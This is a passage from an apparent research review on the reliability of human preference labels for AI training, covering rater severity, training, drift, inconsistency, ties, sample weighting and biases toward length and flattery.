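Suppose the harsh rater scores only A, and an accurate colleague scores B. A gets 4 and B gets 4.5, which reverses their ranking. Milder differences would also reverse many rankings. If rater severity has a standard deviation of half a point, and a different rater scores each answer, severity alone reverses about 24% of pairs whose true gap is half a point. With four raters per answer, it still reverses about 8%.

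The other effects cancel only in part. A rater who moves every score halfway toward 4, the middle of the scale, gives A a 4.5 and B a 4.25. The order is right, but the gap is half as large, and the two may tie on a form that takes only whole numbers. Halo doesn't cancel, because it depends on the answer. Fatigue cancels if it makes a rater equally impatient with both answers, but not if it makes the rater skim the longer one.

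### Training raters before they start

Work psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly with managers and students who score employees' performance. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, describe four kinds. Error training warns raters about halo, severity and similar mistakes. Performance dimension training explains the qualities that raters will score. Behavioral observation training teaches them to notice and remember what employees do, for example by taking notes. Frame-of-reference training gives them a shared idea of what good and bad work look like. In this last kind, trainees score an example and justify their score, then see the correct score and discuss the difference.

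For preference labels, each trainee could judge the two answers about sleep, learn which one the developer's experts chose and why, and then try another pair.

Frame-of-reference training has the best evidence. A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations, which would lower that share to about 69%. Differences in how the studies measured accuracy may explain part of the drop.

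Roch and colleagues also found that Borman's differential accuracy was among the kinds of accuracy that training improved most. It measures how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with experts' scores from one employee to the next. This is encouraging for preference labels, which depend on how a rater orders the answers and not on how severe the rater is overall. But "accuracy" in this research means closeness to expert scores, so the results apply only where experts can say what the right label is.

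Warning raters about errors works less well. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training again reduced only halo, while accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. People who received both did worse than those who received accuracy training alone. A plausible reason is that some work is good in every respect, and raters taught to distrust uniform scores will invent differences. Combining methods worked better for Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, whose trainees came closest to the experts' scores for task performance when they received all four kinds of training. However, the student groups had only 15 to 19 people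 each, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

Discussing the standards may matter less than practicing with them. *Rater training* (2017) compared the components of frame-of-reference training against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the content increased agreement among raters but did not add to these gains in accuracy. A developer who judges a training program by agreement alone could therefore favor teaching the content over the practice and feedback that improve accuracy.

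Results from medical education are also weaker than the meta-analyses suggest. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of examiners who score medical and other health students. Some found modest improvements in reliability or accuracy, others found almost no change, and in some the examiners only became harsher. Where training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, randomized 47 surgeons and found no significant benefit from frame-of-reference training. In another trial of 44 surgeons, described in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, those who took a long version matched the experts 88% of the time, and those who took a short version 80%. That difference wasn't significant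 either, but trials this small can easily miss a useful effect.

These findings support having raters practice on realistic pairs with quick feedback, then testing them on pairs they have not seen. A developer can also make the criteria easier to apply. The Center for Assessment, an American nonprofit that advises on school testing, gives an example in *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020). The criteria in one scoring guide were "a thorough and accurate explanation" and at least two details that "clearly support the argument". The revised criteria were the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes raised agreement by up to 30%.

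### Checking raters during the work

Training wears off, and some raters never absorb it. Testing companies therefore mix responses that experts have already scored in with the others, as the Center for Assessment describes. If a rater's scores on these differ too much from the experts' scores, the company can retrain the rater, have someone rescore the work, or dismiss the rater.

A developer can do the same with preference pairs, but needs more of them than one might expect. Suppose a rater who used to match the experts on 85% of pairs has slipped to 70%. With 20 pairs, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain the drop. With 100 pairs, it is about 4 points, and the drop is clear. But 20 pairs from each of 50 raters are plenty to show whether the workforce as a whole has changed.

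Hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly judges the same pair twice, measure consistency without needing an expert answer. Their timing also helps identify why verdicts change. If verdicts change as often after an hour as after a month, the rater is just inconsistent. If they change more often after a month, and mostly in one direction, the rater's standard has probably drifted. A developer can look for fatigue by placing some repeats early in a shift and others late.

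Raters' standards can also drift when the mix of items they see changes. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) faced this risk in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, for which two annotators marked annoying uses of a common phrase in research papers. The second batch came mostly from 2026, when the phrase was far more common. The researchers kept some 2019 examples in it because people may apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is in the sample. Similarly, as a model improves and bad answers become rare, raters may start to call mediocre ones bad. Keeping some old answers in every batch makes the mix change less and lets researchers check whether raters' standards have moved.

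### Estimating severity

When different raters have scored different answers, a developer can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which psychometricians developed for exams with human examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(*P*_nijk / *P*_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk.

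The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives answer *n* the score *k* instead of the next lower score on criterion *i*. The right side has four terms:

- θ_n is the quality of the answer, which the developer wants to know.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion. High scores may be harder to earn for completeness than for grammar.
- ρ_j is the severity of the rater.
- τ_jk is the threshold for the step up to score *k*, which can differ between raters. A rater with widely spaced thresholds needs very good or very bad work to leave the middle of the scale, so the spread of the thresholds measures avoidance of extreme scores.

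For example, an answer might have a quality of 1, on a criterion with a difficulty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3 between "fair" and "good". For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of "good" over "fair" are 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1, so the probability of "good" rather than "fair" is 73%. For a severe rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. In the fitted model, this difference comes from the raters, and the answer's quality is the same in both cases.

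The method works only if raters' assignments overlap. Suppose five raters score one batch of answers and five others score a second batch. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every answer in the first batch, and 0.5 to the severity of its five raters, leaves every predicted score unchanged. The developer therefore can't tell from the data whether the first batch is better or its raters are more lenient. Collecting several ratings per answer doesn't help if they all come from the same group. Unless the answers were assigned to the two groups at random, the developer needs some raters to score both batches, or all raters to score a common set of answers.

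Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from an early OpenAI study that trained models to summarize text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, producing 6,312 sets of scores. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 depending on the criterion. Three raters tended to be severe and three lenient. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also avoided extreme scores.

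The correction changed the ranking. By raw average, T5, a large model trained on example summaries, came first, and another model trained on examples came second. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback came first and second, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong in the raw scores because lenient raters scored them, and others had looked weak because harsh raters did.

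Severity may not explain the whole change, for two reasons. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and when they did, their severity lowered every source's average equally and could not have affected the ranking. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate one that included source as a further term. Each model has its own zero point, so comparing sources requires assuming that the zero points match. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the result a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of model can change which source ranks first, but not that the new winner is the right one.

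The example also shows how design and modeling depend on each other. The developer has to plan the overlap before collecting any data, and the estimates can then improve the design. In *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, the model identified trainees who had rated particular crews inconsistently, so the trainer knew whom to correct and about what.

### Severity in AI judges

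In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the Rasch model to place nine AI models on a scale set by human raters, who had judged social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A severe rater here is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe, and therefore closer to people.

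Correcting each model by a constant would not be enough, because the models' severity also depended on the question. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and endorsed the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily. Reversing the order of the questions made several models less likely to flag content. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring options fell by almost half.

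Severity also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. When a model picks the more hateful of two comments, its overall severity cancels out, but its extra severity for one group remains if the comments target different groups.

Checking agreement alone would have missed some of these problems. The nine models agreed well on the question about violence, at 0.76 after correcting for chance. But the fitted thresholds for its five response options were out of order, which suggests that the models were not using the options as five increasing levels.

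Correcting for a judge's severity also doesn't show which cases the judge gets wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to eight human raters and 17 small AI judges who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. They then measured how far each summary's ratings still differed from the model's predictions. Human experts and the larger AI judges agreed fairly well about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation between their deviations from the predictions was only 0.09. In the full panels, AI judges were especially erratic when rating a summary's consistency with its source, and people when rating its coherence. A developer could use such results to divide the work, for example by sending consistency checks to people.

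### Drift on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of drift in judgments of AI answers is Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. It uses public data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two answers and can vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". A vote for one answer compares the two with each other, while "both are bad" compares them with the voter's own standard. A voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below *r*, the lowest quality that voter will accept.

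Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed, because each model was either a dated, fixed version published by its company or one that anyone could download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They then followed each pair over time so that a shift toward better or worse models could not affect the result.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

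The answers could have become worse even though the models had not, for example if people asked harder questions. A new kind of visitor could also have arrived. Chen and colleagues tested such explanations by narrowing the comparison:

| Comparison | What it addresses | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | | +1.71 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | Harder questions | +1.30 |
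| Models whose answers kept a stable length | Hidden changes in how companies ran the models | +1.16 |
| Periods between changes to the site | Changes to the screen | +1.03 to +2.61 |
| The same voter over time | New kinds of voters | +1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair | New voters and a changing choice of models | +2.30 |
| First votes, by month of arrival | Experience on the site | +1.25 per month later |

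The rise appears in every row. Existing voters became harsher, and newcomers were already harsher on their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. The timing fits, but model quality on the site rose almost linearly, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit too. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests any change in expectations was gradual. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws. The data contain no prompts or answers, so nobody can check directly whether the questions became harder in ways the site's difficulty tags missed.

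Relative verdicts were much steadier. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a standard error of 0.13. This share stayed flat even though harsher standards could have changed it by removing comparisons between two poor answers from the count. The share fell by up to 9 points in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. The evidence for stability is therefore strong for 2024 and weaker for 2023.

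This kind of drift could easily mislead a developer who collects verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Suppose people reject 17% of an old model's answers in January and 22% of a new model's answers in July. The new model looks worse. But if rejections of an unchanged reference model rose from 17% to 27% over the same six months, about as fast as on Chatbot Arena, then people would have rejected roughly 12% of the new model's answers by January's standard.

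Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted the result. Before the correction, 17 of the models appeared to be getting worse, and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. After it, the average was +0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one a downward trend, so most of the drift, but not all of it, was common to all models.

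A developer could make the correction stricter by saving a set of prompts and answers and having people judge them again each month, because reference models still receive new prompts, whose difficulty can change. It would also help to ask raters separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable, so that a change in how they judge acceptability does not reduce the number of preferences they give.

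Whether to remove the drift depends on what the labels are meant to measure. A rise in expectations is a bias if the goal is to measure a model against a fixed standard, but July's 22% is the right number if the goal is to measure whether today's users are satisfied. A developer shouldn't train on acceptability labels from both periods as if they meant the same thing.

### Errors that the whole workforce shares

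Calibration brings raters to a common standard, but that standard may be wrong. If the experts who wrote the training examples overrate long answers, successful training will teach every rater to do the same, and the raters will then score well on the hidden expert-scored pairs. The Rasch model can't detect the error either, because it measures severity only relative to other raters. Reference items can show that a standard has moved, but not that it was right. To test that, a developer needs outside evidence, such as checkable facts or results from the people who use the answers.

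Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could cause an error shared by many raters. They suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Many raters work for the same few contractors, with similar material and schedules, so the change could affect a large part of a workforce at once.

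This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it has happened in preference data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, a related job. They illustrate the possible effect with a calculation. Suppose raters give 20% of labels while under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If the two answers would otherwise have split the votes evenly, the comforting one gains a score advantage of about 0.12.

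Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

Further training could enlarge the effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength λ. In the ideal case, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 when λ = 0.1.

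Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for validating answers grows with a rater's exposure to distressing material, and that it appears mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. Testing the first prediction requires company records of what each rater saw and when. Even then, a correlation could arise because raters who handle many distressing prompts have learned that comfort is often the better response. A company could separate the two explanations by randomizing the order of work that raters would do anyway and having everyone judge the same reference pairs after either a distressing block or a neutral one.

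## What can design do when raters disagree or have no settled view?

Raters with the same training and standard will still disagree about some answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters split over which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and found that answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% and 44% of them, respectively, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. Errors in the answers contributed in only 14% and 24%.

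These categories describe the texts rather than the people. If a vote splits over a long answer, the raters may firmly prefer different lengths, or they may not care about length and have picked something to finish the task. The remedy depends on which it is:

| Why raters disagree | Typical sign | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| They have no opinion | The same person gives different verdicts on an identical pair | Let raters say so, and don't train on guesses |
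| They form an opinion on the spot | Verdicts change with the wording or the context | Ask about specific qualities, in conditions close to real use |
| They read a word such as "helpful" differently | Each person is consistent, but people explain the word differently | Define the word or split it into several questions |
| They have different values | Each person is consistent, and they agree on what the word means | Keep the disagreement on record and decide whose judgment counts |

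### Missing and improvised opinions

Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the concept to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Non-attitudes do limited damage if they are random guesses. Suppose 60% of raters have a view and favor answer A over answer B by 80 to 20, while the other 40% choose at random. A gets 68% of the votes and still wins, although the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. But raters without a view may all rely on the same cue, such as which answer looks more thorough, and this biases the result. If the cue leads all of them to choose B, A gets 48% and loses.

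A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. This process, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995, helps explain why people may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Such preferences still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. But a study usually samples only one context.

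### What a repeated item can show

Asking raters to judge the same pair again directly tests whether their view is settled. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, and only one of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a move to "about the same" counted as a change. They preferred the same answer in 74% of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the 29 pairs where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs, chance could explain the difference.

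Retest agreement of 68% has more than one explanation. Leaving ties aside, raters could have fixed views on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. They could also lean 80 to 20 toward one answer on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Most labels would be worthless in the first case, whereas all would be informative in the second. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both would produce three identical verdicts 52% of the time. With four showings, the mix of fixed views and random choices would produce a two–two split on 24% of pairs, compared with 15% for the steady lean. Few developers will pay for four showings, so retests are more useful for finding unstable pairs than for working out why they are unstable.

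Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That many repeats is enough to catch a rater who answers at random but, as with expert-scored pairs, not enough to measure one rater's consistency precisely.

Some judgments are much steadier. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a long delay in the opposite order. No rating moved by more than one point. Similarity is easier to judge than quality, so a developer should run retests on the question its raters will answer rather than rely on a consistency figure from another task.

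### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt differently, by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

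This classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what anyone could plausibly care about. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, it can't show how common non-attitudes are. Some of the score changes may also reflect the study's design. PRISM collected scores for several answers at a time, so the greeting could have received 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing PRISM scores only within a single turn of a conversation.

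For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of all of them from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

Two of these pairs show why it matters whether raters change in the same direction. Both prompts in one pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between the prompts, but the average ratings were 48 and 49 because the changes canceled out. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of raters changed their rating by that much, but the averages were 80 and 65. A larger pool of raters would average out the changes in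 the first pair but wouldn't remove the gap in the second. The reactor prompts also may not have been equivalent to a careful reader, since only one of them mentioned "ignoring alarms".

The team's 15-person survey on wording found a statistically significant shift for one of two pairs of harm prompts. With so few participants, this result shows only that such shifts can happen.

### Does filtering remove noise or a kind of person?

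The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. Nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

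inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than raters in the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

Both headline numbers overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% of labels changed seems to be the sum of two results. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels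 of inconsistent raters changed it on 11 (7.3%). One label in nine is still a lot, though the share would probably be smaller in a dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

More importantly, the excluded ratings may not have been noise. A theme in PluriHarms contains both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who distinguishes between them will have a high variance for a good reason. Suppose the five most serious of ten prompts form one theme. A strict rater gives 100 to all five and 0 to the rest, while a lenient rater gives 100 only to the two most serious and 0 to the rest. Both would repeat every rating exactly if asked again. But the strict rater's inconsistency is 0, because the scores within the theme are identical, and the lenient rater's is about 1.7. In this example, filtering would exclude the lenient rater even though neither rater's scores contain any noise.

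This shows that a strong link between inconsistency and leniency can arise without any instability. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the real data, where some ratings surely were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. Traits barely predict harm ratings either, and explained about 2% of the variation in Li and colleagues' main analysis of traits. A filter could therefore reduce the diversity of opinion by removing most of the lenient raters, while leaving the mix of ages, incomes and political views almost unchanged.

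A safer filter would repeat identical items and drop unstable judgments before dropping raters. The developer should also compare the average ratings of the raters removed and those kept. If they differ, the filter has changed whose standard the labels represent, and users of the data need both sets of results. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### Raters who defend the wrong answer

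A rater's written explanation may not be good evidence of a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed workers the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. In their explanations, workers mentioned only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

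AI models coded the explanations, with some manual checking. In 21% of the swapped trials, the explanation drew on the text the person had rejected. In 35.5%, it was too vague to match either answer ("Good response. I like it"). In 34.5%, it described the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that people kept some memory of their choice. Some participants who hadn't objected to the swaps at the time also described them in a questionnaire afterward.

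The experiment shows that people can forget which text they chose and give sincere-sounding reasons for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because raters recorded them before the swap and Wu did not ask anyone to judge a pair again. A person can choose for a good reason and soon forget the text, especially when the screen no longer displays both answers. Despite the 91% figure, developers can conclude only that an explanation collected after a choice can't validate it. Keeping both answers on the screen should help, as should asking raters to judge particular qualities before they choose.

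Wu also flipped labels at random before training small reward models. Flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a good deal of instability. But the swap experiment doesn't estimate how many real labels are wrong.

### Letting raters decline to choose

A forced choice records a preference even when the rater has none. Offering a tie helps, but a tie can mean that both answers are equally good, that both are useless, or that the rater can't tell which is better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties make up 30% to 40% of votes in three datasets of public model comparisons. Ties were more than a third more likely on very easy questions, with a similar increase on very objective ones. For example, two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie on that question even if one is far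 better at everything else.

Ties also carry information about the models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were more frequent between models with similar win rates, so discarding them makes preferences look clearer than they are. Developers therefore need to keep ties and distinguish what they mean by offering separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't judge". *PairPref* (2026) uses a related design, in which annotators select every acceptable reply and can mark a case as uncertain.

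Another approach keeps the forced choice and adds a confidence rating. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators had to pick one of two reports but could mark their confidence as low, which sent the pair for another judgment. This works if the first annotator was tired or lacked expertise, but if nobody has a view, the second judgment is also a guess.

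A "can't judge" button also lets bored raters skip hard pairs. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner will reveal who does that. If undecided raters differ from the others, say because they know less about the subject, the remaining votes represent only people who feel able to judge.

### One word, several meanings

Repeated items can't reveal that raters read a word such as "helpful" differently, because each of them may still be consistent.

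Psychometricians look for this with a test for differential item functioning. The test compares people from different groups who have the same level of the quality a question should measure, and checks whether they still answer differently. Matching people this way is essential because groups can have different average answers even when the question works identically for everyone (*Differential Item Functioning*, 2026).

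For preference labels, a developer could have nurses and programmers score the same answers for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. Suppose the groups agree on accuracy and clarity, but nurses score reassuring answers a point higher on helpfulness. General severity can't explain that gap, since it would affect all three scores. The gap is a reason to examine the question, but it doesn't prove bias. Nurses may define "helpful" differently, or they may share the programmers' definition and value reassurance more. Interviews can help distinguish the two, as can an experiment that gives a precise definition to a randomly chosen half of each group. If the definition closes the gap, the word was the problem; otherwise, different values become the likelier explanation.

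Shared definitions don't remove every difference between raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, gave 1,095 people in the United States and Germany the same definitions of qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men still rated answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The study had no group without definitions, so it can't show how much they helped. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85% of cases, but that figure counts even one-point differences. With about three raters and a five-point scale, purely random ratings would differ in 96% of cases.

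When raters disagree because their values differ, the developer can at least store every vote instead of only the majority's. But that alone is not enough. Even when Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on every individual vote, the models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided raters as on pairs with broad agreement.

### Choosing and weighting the people

If values differ, the result depends on who votes. The best remedy for an unrepresentative pool is to draw raters at random from the target population, or to use stratified sampling, which draws separately from groups such as age bands so that each has its proper share. If the pool already exists, a developer can weight it. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses the standard formula from survey research:

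weight of a group = its share of the population / its share of the raters.

Suppose people over 50 are 40% of the population but only 20% of raters. To match the population, each older rater gets a weight of 2 and each younger rater gets 0.75. If 70% of the older raters and 50% of the younger ones prefer the plainer answer, weighting raises its share from 54% to 58%.

The correction reduces precision. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives 800 here instead of 1,000. If only 2% of the raters were over 50, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample would fall to about 120. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) adds that weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters. Weighting also assumes that the over-50s who take labeling work judge like those who don't, which nobody can check from the labels.

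Someone has to choose a population before the formula can be applied. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveys American users of AI assistants, so it weights its sample to resemble that group. Weighting it to match all adults would have introduced bias. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks an AI should be allowed to say would need to weight the sample to match all adults.

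### Drawing a panel by lottery

Sana and colleagues tried to make preference data more representative through sortition, which means selecting a panel by lottery, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. They started with 1,394 PRISM raters and set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status to match American adults. An algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 people that met the quotas. It maximized the smallest chance any rater had of being selected, then the next smallest, and so on, so that nobody's chance was needlessly close to zero.

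They trained one model only on the preferences of a single panel. For another, they kept all the raters but weighted each by π_*i*, the probability that the lottery would select that person. The two methods share the same objective on average. If *L_i* is rater *i*'s average training penalty and *k* is the panel size, then

expected penalty over all possible panels = (1/*k*) Σ π_*i* *L_i*.

The researchers compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 judged which answers to 3,000 questions followed the principles best. The panel model beat the model trained on the full, unweighted pool 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model won only 52.0% against the same model.

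Better representation probably wasn't the only cause of the 61.8%, because the weighted model was meant to reflect the same mix of people and gained less. The lottery may have drawn an unusually good panel. The panel also supplied only a tenth as much data, and since every model trained for the same number of steps, the panel model trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues retrained it for fewer steps and the ranking held, but that still meant about 12 passes through the data. Training on 145 raters drawn without quotas would show how much the quotas matter. The 52.0% is also ambiguous, because the weighted model gave each person equal total influence before weighting, while the unweighted one gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons.

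Demographic quotas are also a loose substitute for values, as Sana and colleagues acknowledge. Only 56 of the 145 people on the "American" panel came from the US part of PRISM, and 27 came from the UK part. A retired British Protestant and a retired American Protestant can fill the same quotas but may disagree about guns or health care.

Even a perfect sample would not settle which answer a model should give. If 70% of American adults prefer one answer to a question about abortion, a representative panel will show 70%. The developer still has to decide whether the model should give that answer to the other 30%, or to people in other countries, and defend that decision.

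## Why do length, formatting, confidence and flattery survive a well-run study?

Length, formatting, confidence and flattery are part of the answers raters judge, so shuffling the answers, hiding the models' names and choosing raters at random don't remove their influence. A long answer that wins votes by looking thorough keeps its advantage. Training raters won't help either, unless it tells them how much length should count.

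Length, lists, a confident tone and agreement with the user can all be signs of a good answer, so it makes sense for a rater with a few minutes per pair to use them as shortcuts. The shortcuts fail when an answer has these features but isn't good. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a randomized study of 369 people judging AI debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points although the underlying evidence was unchanged.

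### Changing one property at a time

The strongest way to measure how much a property sways raters is to edit only that property, as Tierney and colleagues did with humility, and randomize which version each rater sees. Suppose answer A beats its rival with 60% of the votes, and a padded copy of A beats the same rival with 65%. In log-odds these are 0.41 and 0.62, so the padding adds 0.21. The rival and A's content are the same in both comparisons, so their effects cancel out. Votes on existing pairs can't provide this estimate, as the earlier example with a gap of 0.9 showed. A researcher can also show the two versions side by side, which needs fewer raters but makes the change more obvious.

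Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it may also fix typos or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) introduced a correction in which the model rewrites twice, first adding the property to the original answer and then removing it from the result. Raters or reward models compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any change that both rewrites share cancels out.

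*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method for five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs and could declare a tie. On average, the correlation between having more of a property and winning the human vote was slightly negative, at −0.12, so people don't automatically reward such features when the content stays the same. However, the correlation varied widely between properties.

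### Length

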